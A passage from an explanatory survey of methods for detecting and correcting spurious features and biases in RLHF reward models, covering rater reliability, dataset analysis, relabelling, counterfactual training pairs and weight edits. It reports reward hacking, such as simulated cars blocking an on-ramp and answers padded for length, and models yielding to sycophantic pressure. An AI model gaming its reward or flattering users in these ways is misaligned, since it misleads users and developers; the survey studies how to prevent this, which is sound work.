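The reward splits in the same way, into r_reason = h_reason · t and r_rest = h_rest · t. Training uses three losses. The first is a Bradley-Terry loss on r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. The second limits how much r_rest can contribute to the preference. In the stricter version, this loss is the squared difference between the two behaviours' r_rest values. The third prevents the whole reward from collapsing into the direction of the reason.

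Suppose a robot lifts a large red cube in one recording and a small blue cube in the other, and a person prefers the first because the cube is larger. The network scores the first recording 4 points higher, but only 1 of those points comes from the direction of the reason. Ordinary training would change little, because a gap of 4 already predicts the choice with 98% probability. The reason loss uses only the 1-point gap, which predicts the choice with 73% probability, so training widens that gap. The strict second loss squares the other 3 points, which may come from colour, giving 3² = 9, and training reduces them towards zero.

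In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues generated 1,000 preference pairs for each task, in which the preferred behaviour always handled the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red when the task was picking it up and always blue when the task was placing it in a bin. They then tested the reward models on pairs with the colours swapped.

| Training method | Accuracy when picking, colours swapped | Accuracy when placing, colours swapped |
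|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons used in an extra loss | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

All four methods ranked at least 94% of pairs correctly when the colours matched the training data, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. The method in the second row, adapted from Peng and colleagues, trains a separate score to predict the choice from the reason, which does not stop the reward itself from depending on colour. The task description also mentioned the larger cube in every case, so the comparison-only model received the right word, but no loss tied the preference to it. When Hwang and colleagues removed the loss on r_rest, ReCouPLe's average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%, so preventing the model from attributing the preference to other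 features seems to matter most.

With four tasks instead of two, the strict version did worse than comparisons alone, ranking 86.0% of the colour-swapped pulling pairs correctly against 90.7%. It assumes that the two behaviours are equal in every respect the reason doesn't mention, which is often false. The looser version requires only that the reason contributes more to the preference than everything else. It did better in a test where the reasons varied and the background colour was the misleading clue. On one task in that test, accuracy was 90.0% with the looser version, 76.0% with the strict one and 22.7% with comparisons alone. Answers from a chat assistant differ in many legitimate ways, and raters prefer them for many reasons, so the looser version would probably be the better starting point for language.

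In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues also measured performance with 200 to 2,000 pairs per task. As the data increased, performance on picking with swapped colours rose from 57.3% to 69.3% with comparisons alone, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with the strict version of ReCouPLe. Additional comparisons alone may have helped because the two tasks paired colour and size in opposite ways, which gives some indication that colour is not the cause.

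All the preferences and reasons in these experiments came from programs. Every reason in the cube experiment was true and named the feature that had produced the label. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly.

### Comparisons aimed at an existing reward's errors

When a developer already has a reward that works in most cases, people's time is best spent on the cases where it fails. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the flawed reward and learns a correction g:

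r_repaired = r_flawed + g.

The correction, g, starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and records its behavior. It then collects preferences between these recordings and others from a reference policy, which might follow simple rules or be an older version of the system. These preferences are used to update g.

The comparisons are informative because the policy does whatever the reward overvalues. In one test, a reward for average traffic speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp, because keeping other cars off the motorway raised the average. Comparing this behaviour with ordinary driving exposes the fault, even if nobody thought of on-ramps beforehand. Similarly, a reward for length alone would lead a language model to write long wrong answers. Comparing those with the starting model's shorter answers would produce the conflicting pairs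 that the 100-pair dataset lacked.

The loss for g has three parts:

L = L_preference(r_flawed + g) + λ₁ · A + λ₂ · B.

A is the average of g² over the pairs that the flawed reward already ranks correctly, which discourages unnecessary changes to those scores. B is the average of g² over the pairs that it ranks wrongly, counting only the preferred behaviour in each pair. Suppose the flawed reward gives 5 to blocking the ramp and 3 to letting cars merge. The correction could reverse the order by raising the score for merging or lowering the score for blocking. B penalizes the first option, so the method mostly lowers the score of the bad behaviour. The researchers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ over time in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

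Only the gap between two answers' scores matters in a reward model for language, so lowering the padded answer's score would have the same effect on that pair as raising its rival's. The two corrections would affect other pairs differently, though. Lowering the padded answer's score is likely to lower the scores of other padded answers, while raising the rival's score might reward some irrelevant feature of the rival.

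Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated control problems: traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. After two rounds, it did better than every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives. Replacing the three-part loss with the standard preference loss made the results worse and less stable, because the repaired reward began to favour the reference policy's mistakes. The method worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy.

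The evidence for language models is again indirect. The flawed rewards in these experiments were explicit formulas written by people, and the preferences came from a simulated rater that had access to the true reward. In the insulin problem, performance eventually declined when the researchers kept training a policy on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair. The method also cannot remove a bias that the raters share.

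### Do people know why they chose?

Stated reasons are useful only if they are true, and psychologists have long had reason to doubt that they are. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to reward position, and their stated reasons would not correct the error.

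In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters of AI responses show choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. He recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, he showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. In four of the 20 trials, it was the response they had rejected. The page left out the other response and didn't indicate whether the one shown had been A or B.

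The 50 participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants missed all four of their swaps. Wu then had LLM raters classify what each written reason referred to and checked the classifications by hand.

| What the reason referred to | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
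| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People's reasons look worse from the 91% figure than from the table. Only about a fifth of the reasons defended the substituted response by citing its content. About a third described the response the person had actually chosen, which suggests that these participants remembered something of their original reasons. Vague reasons may be the larger practical problem, because a comment such as "Good response. I like it" does not identify any feature.

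There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this result to preference data. An ordinary annotation platform records the choice when the rater clicks, so a later swap would not change the label. Wu acknowledges that such platforms often keep both responses on screen and don't usually ask for a written reason. He also cites pupil-size measurements suggesting that some people in such experiments detect the swap without reporting it, but replies that a platform would not record this either. The undetected swaps also don't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false, although the stockings experiment suggests that some may be.

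### How wrong labels affect the reward

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much wrong labels weaken the reward signal, measured as the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses in the test set. He swapped the labels of randomly selected HH-RLHF pairs and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping the labels in 16.3% of the training pairs halved the gap in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one.

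| Share of labels swapped | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Accuracy barely falls when few labels are wrong, but it drops to the level of guessing when half are wrong. A developer who tracked only accuracy could therefore easily miss a 10% label error rate.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this pattern, since random labeling errors shrink the fitted gap but don't close it until half the labels are wrong. For a response that raters would otherwise choose 90% of the time, the gap halves when 19% of the labels are wrong, compared with 25% when raters are almost evenly divided. So a smaller gap with stable accuracy does not by itself mean that the reward model has learned the wrong feature.

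Wu found some signs that it had, though. The correlation between length and score in the smaller model rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The model seems to have relied more on length because the labels gave weaker evidence about quality. Which labels were swapped also mattered. Swapping a random 30% led the smaller model to rank about 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Swapping only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps raised this to 40%. People are probably least certain about such close pairs, so real labeling errors may do more harm than random ones.

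The errors also affected best-of-N selection. Wu had the reward models choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged their choices with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Every model's own scores still rose as N increased. The judge was itself a reward model with a slight length bias, so it measured quality only approximately.

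Replacing the raters with language models would not clearly make the reasons more reliable. Wu told 15 LLMs that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But when DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only a choice without a written explanation, its rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The models gave in even more often when Wu stated their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models with valid results for this test.

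### Asking for a standard instead of a cause

The question "Why did you choose this answer?" requires raters to know what influenced them, whereas "Should flattery count?" requires them only to know what they want from an assistant. The second question is also the relevant one when raters share a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. Few raters would say they chose an answer because it agreed with them, but many might say that an assistant should not agree with a false belief.

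In a user study, Peng and colleagues gave 36 participants explicit rules for scoring mushrooms and asked them to answer according to those rules. Reward models trained on their answers learned faster when participants gave preferences about features and descriptions as well as choices. This is some evidence that people can communicate a standard they know, but because the researchers supplied the rules, the study does not show that people can identify their own motives.

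Wu recommends having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which should help with features that are nearly always bad. For a feature such as length, a developer could instead show raters a counterfactual pair, point out the one difference and ask whether it should affect the score for this prompt. Keeping both responses on screen while raters write their reasons would also remove the conditions that made Wu's swaps hard to notice. Pointing out a feature may lead raters to give the answer they think the developer wants, so it would be sensible to include some pairs in which the feature is clearly useful.

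### What reasons cost

Peng and colleagues also compared the effort that different questions required, with 12 participants in each group. Participants who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than those who gave only overall preferences, and found it harder to describe what they preferred. Those who compared features and also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer. The longer set of questions oddly appeared to require less effort, but with such small groups this may be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that people can give reasons without extra effort.

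With XMD, two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text to correct the words the tool had highlighted, compared with about 110 seconds to mark the important words from scratch. Neither figure shows how long a plain label takes.

Annotators don't need to give a reason for every pair. When Hwang and colleagues kept the reasons for only 25% of their pairs, the strict version of ReCouPLe still ranked 78.3% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly. With twice as many pairs and no reasons, the figure was 69.3%. By these figures, a developer with 1,000 pairs would gain more from adding 250 reasons than from adding another 1,000 pairs, even if each reason cost as much as four comparisons.

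That calculation assumes that every reason is correct and specific, as the simulated ones were. In Wu's experiment, 35.5% of the reasons were too vague to identify anything. If ordinary raters were equally vague, they would have to give about 1.55 reasons for each usable one, and finding the false reasons would take additional work.

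## Correcting the preference data and the training objective

A developer who knows which feature is causing the problem can retrain the reward model on better data or with a different loss. The right repair depends on why the reward model gives the feature a bonus. If raters voted for something the developer doesn't want to reproduce, it makes sense to reverse their votes. In the example of 100 pairs, however, the raters chose correct answers that also happened to be longer. Reversing those votes would teach the model to prefer wrong answers, so it helps to look at the pairs behind a signal before changing anything.

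### Finding out what a dataset rewards

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search a preference dataset for features that correlate with human choices, without choosing candidate features in advance. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct each difference from a small number of active features. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.

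These features have no names at first, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A smaller language model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with its actual values.

Finally, they regress the human choice on each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ),

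where z_j is the amount by which feature j separates response A from response B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. They convert the coefficient β_j into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins if it has the feature and its length stays the same. Revel and colleagues also used regression, but they explained a reward model's scores with a preset list of features. Here the outcome is the human choice itself, so the method can expose a problem before anyone trains a reward model.

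The features capture much of what a reward model would learn. Their average score for predicting human choices was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features also partly match the reasons people gave for their choices. In one dataset, 60.4% of the raters' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched one of four inactive features picked at random.

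Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not have caused the choices. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. The regression therefore can't separate a feature's effect from that of correctness when the two are correlated, as length and correctness were in the 100 pairs.

### Seven datasets, conflicting preferences

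They applied the method to votes from Arena, questions and answers from Reddit, and five other datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference mixture for the open model Tulu 3. The table shows some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
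| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

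Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the strongest preference in PRISM was against it. Developers often mix such datasets, and opposing preferences can then largely cancel out, as the medical experts' and the other raters' preferences did in the earlier example.

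The preference against sustainability in Community Alignment shows why a developer should read the pairs before changing labels. About 75% of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The labels are reasonable, but a reward model trained on them might also penalise sustainability when a user asks about it. Reversing the labels would reward irrelevant remarks, so adding prompts where the topic matters would be a better fix.

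Other preferences differ between people without being errors. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset disliked the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists more than any other feature, yet an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate weight on this feature for each rater, which slightly improved predictions of that rater's other choices.

Developers can't learn from a dataset whether people care about a feature that never varies among its responses. The sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, so developers can also check which features vary before they pay raters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, responses sampled from 21 models differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses meant to reflect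 diverse values, and they differed more in content.

### Reversing the votes against refusals

The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response had correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Responses that avoided sexual descriptions also lost 14 points. This effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so irritation at refusals does not fully explain such votes.

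Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabelled data. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Swapping 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's confidence interval.

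One human decision had this large an effect because, once the researchers had judged the feature, the method selected the pairs. The decision overrides votes that accurately recorded what Arena's users chose, but it makes sense if the developer wants an assistant that refuses harmful requests. However, the feature describes refusals in general, so more of the refusals further down the ranking may concern harmless requests, and voters would be right to object to those. Someone should therefore read the pairs near the cut-off before swapping more labels.

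Swapping the labels also changed a vote-based ranking of 30 language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, which Arena uses to rate models from their wins and losses, and 16 models moved by at least 50 points. So unwanted votes can mislead even a developer who uses them only to choose a model.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training pairs

Sometimes a developer knows that an answer is bad but not which feature produced it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace such an answer to training pairs and then reduce their influence on the reward model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. They represent each response by the reward model's last hidden state h, and each training pair by the difference between the hidden states of its preferred and rejected responses. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of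 h, so if h is a weighted average of these differences, the score is the same weighted average of the pairs' score gaps.

Suppose a bluffing answer scores 3, and its hidden state is halfway between the hidden-state differences for two training pairs. If the score gaps in those pairs are 4 and 2, they account for the whole score (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3). The algorithm adds training pairs, starting with those closest to the bad answer, until a weighted average of them reproduces its hidden state. If no average can, the algorithm explains the closest point an average can reach. In the worst case, the computation grows with the number of pairs to the power of 4.5, so doubling the dataset could make it about 23 times slower.

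To unlearn the selected pairs S, the method runs training backwards:

θ_new = θ − α · ∇L(θ, S),

where θ stands for the reward model's weights, α is the learning rate and L is the average log-probability of the recorded choices. Normal training raises L, while this update lowers it. The policy then trains on the new scores, but only for prompts where its answers were bad. On the other prompts, a KL penalty keeps it close to the old policy.

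To identify the bad answers the method requires, Liu and colleagues had the policy answer 500 held-out prompts and marked an answer as unsatisfactory if another reward model scored it below a human-chosen threshold. In four dialogue experiments, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of its starting model 67–68% of the time before unlearning and 76–80% afterwards. In four summarisation experiments, the rates rose from 68–71% to 73–80%. The gains were generally smaller across all 500 prompts than on those with unsatisfactory answers, and the researchers suspect that some good answers got slightly worse. They compared the results with policies that had not had the extra training, so the training itself may account for part of the gain.

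The listed pairs are also better treated as leads than as proven causes. The method explains a single score as if it were a gap between two, although reward model scores have no natural zero. Unlearning also can't separate features that always occur together. Each of the 100 pairs raises the weights on correctness and length by the same amount, so unlearning any of them would lower both equally. The method is better suited to pairs with misleading labels, the case Liu and colleagues set out to study.

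### Adding counterfactual pairs

When the labels are sound but the features coincide, the data lack comparisons that would separate the features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests whether synthetic pairs can supply such comparisons for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers first measured how much four reward models and three LLM judges differed from people. For each feature, they used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to make 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the human preference.

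They measure skew, which is how often a model or a person chooses the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People liked structure nearly as much, so miscalibration was only about 15% for structure, but it was over 50% for jargon and for vagueness.

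People mildly disliked these features, whose presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices, while reward models favoured them, with an average correlation of +0.36. The models' training data partly explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which would justify a bonus of only 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. For structure, the share was 65.5%, which would justify 0.64 points. The researchers conclude that reward models can exaggerate small imbalances in their data.

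To repair the reward models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They left the preferred response and its label unchanged. For example, if a plain explanation of how vaccines work had won against a less accurate one, the new pair would compare the same winner with a version of the loser full of needless technical terms. The researchers mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Arena, to keep the data from becoming too unusual, and fine-tuned the reward models on the mixture.

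Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, though the improvement was uneven. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench barely changed.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Structure | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |

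Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3% and sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The original models already chose sycophantic versions less often than people did, and structured versions about equally often, so training pairs that penalised these features moved the models' choices further from people's. With only 100 pairs per feature, changes of three to five points could also be partly due to chance.

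After the repair, the reward models still disagreed with the majority on almost a third of the pairs. The result for sycophancy is especially weak, because people were almost evenly divided between the two versions. A model that chose at random would disagree with them about 50% of the time, not much more often than the repaired models did.

The halved difference in skew is also less of an improvement than it sounds. If people choose the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it in the other 50, their skew is identical but they disagree on every pair. A reward model needs to predict when people want a feature, not only how often.

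All the tests used single questions in English. Sycophancy may work differently in longer conversations, where a user can repeat a mistaken claim or object to a correction.

### Separating length from content

Length is difficult to correct this way because a longer answer may contain more of what the user wants. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) therefore create two kinds of pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. In the first, the responses have the same content but different lengths, because an LLM has added or removed filler and repetition. In the second, the responses have the same length but one has worse content, for instance because it has lost important details.

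They use the first kind to diagnose the reward model. Suppose it prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. An LLM writes several versions of A that keep its content but match B's length, and several versions of B that match A's length. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they conclude that the original preference was due to length.

In the revised training data, the shortened version of A loses to B, so the model learns that B is better when their lengths match. The original A also beats a version of the same length with worse content, so the model still learns to reward better content. Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and led the policy to write more concise answers.

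The method works only if any preference between equally long responses reflects content. A reward model might have chosen B because it sounded more confident, in which case the new label would reinforce another spurious signal. Shortening A can also remove something useful without the check for equal content detecting it. It would be sensible to show people some of the reversed pairs before training on them. If they still prefer A, the method has reversed a sound judgement.

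### What a tie teaches

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses synthetic pairs in which only the rejected response has the unwanted feature. Lowering the feature's weight always lowers the loss on these pairs, even if the weight is already negative. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the weights on correctness and length add up to 2.94. If we add pairs in which a short correct answer always beats a long wrong one, the loss on the new pairs keeps falling as the correctness weight minus the length weight grows. If training stops when this difference is 5, the weight on correctness is 3.97 and the weight on length is −1.03, so the model penalises length.

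A tie avoids this because, as the previous section explained, its loss is lowest when the feature has no weight. According to Moya and colleagues, a spurious feature can gain weight by predicting the winner directly or by accompanying another feature that does. Neither happens in a clean tie, because the responses differ only in the spurious feature and neither response wins.

The experiments with language models covered two tasks. In the first, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 recommended one of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on price, distance, star rating and random noise, while seven other details, including the building's age, were only correlated with value in the training data. Each tie paired a hotel with a copy whose seven details came from another hotel. In the second task, the safe answer always won and usually contained more emojis, and each tie paired the safe answer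 with a copy without emojis. The tests reversed both correlations.

| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with the 500 ties that had the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones, as did 500 selected ties on emojis. This selection rule performed about as well on hotels as a more computationally demanding one that estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the spurious features, and it did better on emojis. In the simplest simulations, however, some ties slightly increased that reliance.

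These results are encouraging but come from artificial tasks, where a program could change the spurious details without affecting anything else. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to make reliable ties from ordinary preference data or how many to use.

### Giving length its own output

A developer can also leave the pairs unchanged and alter how the reward model learns from them. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early method that did this to correct length bias. As Wang and colleagues describe it, ODIN gives the reward model two linear outputs to separate length from content quality. The policy then trains only on the quality output.

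The labels don't determine how to divide a score between the two outputs, just as they didn't determine the two weights in the 100 pairs. ODIN relies on a decision to assign anything related to length to the length output. Later methods apply similar reasoning to several features at once, or to any feature a developer can measure.

### Penalising a list of shortcuts

Ye and colleagues call their method PRISM, though it has nothing to do with the dataset of the same name. The developer chooses a list of shortcut features and a way to measure each. Ye and colleagues counted characters to measure length, for instance, and had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how much a response agreed with or flattered the user. If Φ_j is the value of feature j, the loss is

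L = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁ · K) + λ₂ · R.

K measures how similar the two responses are on the listed features:

K = Σ α_j · exp(−(Φ_j(y⁺) − Φ_j(y⁻))² / ω_j²),

where the weights α_j add up to 1 and ω_j sets how quickly similarity fades. K is 1 if the responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ widely. Subtracting it makes the loss demand a larger score gap when the responses match, because the difference in quality must then come from something else. Ye and colleagues let λ₁ rise to at most 0.1, so this effect is mild. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, a matched pair changes the weights with a strength of 0.130 instead of 0.119.

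R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature within a training batch. For example, a correlation of 0.5 with length adds 0.25. Unlike K, R directly discourages the model from giving higher scores to longer or more flattering responses.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.8 on RewardBench. Among models of the same size, an ordinary reward model scored 84.7 and the best rival method scored 87.0. On RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle differences in content and style, the resulting model had the highest average of the models compared, at 71.0 against 70.1 for the runner-up. However, it scored 46.9 on that benchmark's hardest comparisons, while the best rival scored 53.0.

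The model's scores also had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. This shows that the penalty worked, but it is weaker evidence that the reward is right, because an unbiased reward can correlate with length. In an earlier example, long responses scored 1 point higher on average only because more of them were correct. To bring the correlation to zero without changing the reward for correctness, the model would have to subtract 1 point from every long response. It would then overcorrect, scoring a short correct answer above an equally correct long one.

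### Requiring independence from a feature

Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that changing an irrelevant feature should leave the score alone. Testing that directly takes counterfactual pairs, which are hard to make for length. They therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the scores should be statistically independent of the feature. They divide responses into groups by the feature's value, such as five ranges of length, and train on

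L = L_preference + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where L_preference is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, P_m is the distribution of scores in group m, and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. It can catch patterns that a correlation misses. If a reward model gave a bonus to medium-length responses and none to short or long ones, the correlation with length could be zero, but the distributions would differ.

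A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Comparing long preferred responses only with short preferred ones should remove some of the difference in quality that makes full independence too strict.

They tested both versions on their "Yes, you are right." data, described earlier. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 answers sampled from the trained policy. The basic penalty reduced that share to 62.64%, and the version with separate groups reduced it to 19.78%. Because the users in these prompts were always right, the result shows only that the penalty can discourage a stock phrase.

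Another experiment used reviews in which one topic, such as food or price, always appeared with a positive opinion. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the version with separate groups reduced a measure of the resulting bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 99.0%. It also reduced the bias for film reviews, but its average accuracy on those that mentioned the topic was about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model. The basic version reached 88% but removed less of the bias. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to later research, so a developer would have to try both versions.

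Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. As with a bias strength of zero, opposite effects on different prompts could still cancel out.

### What a person has to supply

The repairs require different amounts and kinds of human judgement.

| Repair | What a person supplies |
|---|---|
| Reversing votes, as Movva and colleagues did | A verdict on a feature that the method has found |
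| Tracing and unlearning, as Liu and colleagues did | A standard for marking answers as good or bad |
| Counterfactual pairs, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | A named feature that should lose |
| Ties, as Moya and colleagues used them | A named feature that should not count, and a way to change it alone |
| Penalties, as used by Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | One or more named features, and a way to measure each |

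Naming a feature takes little effort and can affect thousands of pairs, but it helps only with problems that someone has noticed. The automated searches described earlier, including RewardExplainer, can suggest features to name. People can mark bad answers without knowing which feature is involved, although this provides less precise information for the repair.

A method that needs no human input beyond the original labels would be more convenient, but it would have to assume which features are spurious, because the labels in the 100 pairs fit many different rewards equally well. RRM, a reward training method from 2025, is an example. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes it as removing context-free artifacts, meaning features that raise the score whatever the prompt is. RRM doesn't need a list of features, but it assumes that a feature is spurious if its value doesn't depend on the prompt.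 That assumption covers padding, but it also covers desirable features such as correct spelling and good manners.

One of the guarantees by Ng and colleagues instead assumes that genuine preferences are the ones all raters share. Movva and colleagues' findings across the seven datasets give reason to doubt this. They found two consistent preferences, one for direct and relevant answers and one for structured formatting. Preferences about harmful requests conflicted, since HH-RLHF's raters favoured deflecting them and Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals. A reward model that kept only shared preferences would therefore still reward formatting such as lists, but would not reward refusing to help with a crime.

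Even methods that need no new annotations depend on someone's list of features to treat as shortcuts. Ye and colleagues point out that their method needs no extra attribute labels, because programs and GPT-4o measure the features. But their list of shortcuts includes creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy. Their loss penalises any correlation between the reward model's score and the listed features, and most people would want the score to correlate with helpfulness. The small weight on the penalty may have limited the damage. A person who read the list before training could have questioned whether creativity and helpfulness belonged on it.

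The objection therefore applies to any method that changes the reward, but not to methods that only describe the data, which can leave the decision to people. With 32 features per dataset, the analysis by Movva and colleagues produced at most 224 short descriptions for all seven datasets, few enough for one person to read and decide which need a closer look.

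## Inspecting and editing the inside of a trained reward model

A developer with access to a reward model's weights can also change how the trained model computes its score, without changing the training data. Most such edits need no new training run, and the developer can undo them. They work only if the model represents the unwanted feature separately from the features people want, which is true for some spurious signals but not all.

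### Removing a direction

The score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the last hidden state h. To find a feature in h, Fein and colleagues average h over examples with the feature and over examples without it, then subtract the second average from the first. They divide the difference by its length to get a direction p of length 1. If h had only two coordinates, and averaged (3, 6) for long answers and (3, 2) for short ones, the difference would be (0, 4) and p would be (0, 1). The two groups need to match in other respects, because the difference includes anything else that distinguishes them on average.

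The edit then removes the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(pᵀh)p.

Here pᵀh measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if an answer has h = (3, 4) and the final layer has weights w = (1, 0.5), the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. With p = (0, 1), pᵀh is 4, and removing all of it (α = 1) leaves h_new = (3, 0), which lowers the score to 3 by removing the 2 points that came from length.

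Editing the weights gives the same result. Subtracting α(pᵀw)p from w turns (1, 0.5) into (1, 0), and the original hidden state then scores 3 as well. The developer doesn't need to know whether the model rewards or penalises the feature. If the second weight were −0.5, the original score would be 1, and the edit would raise it to 3.

People decide that a feature should not affect the reward and provide a way to produce examples that differ in that feature. For hedging, Fein and colleagues used a template in which one version of each answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other stated the answer plainly.

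### Length bias and its overcorrection

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. To test the effect of length, they used GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. They had a Llama model generate correct and incorrect solutions of about 170 to 180 words, then rewrite the correct ones at an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the edit.

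| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | After | Long correct solution, before | After |
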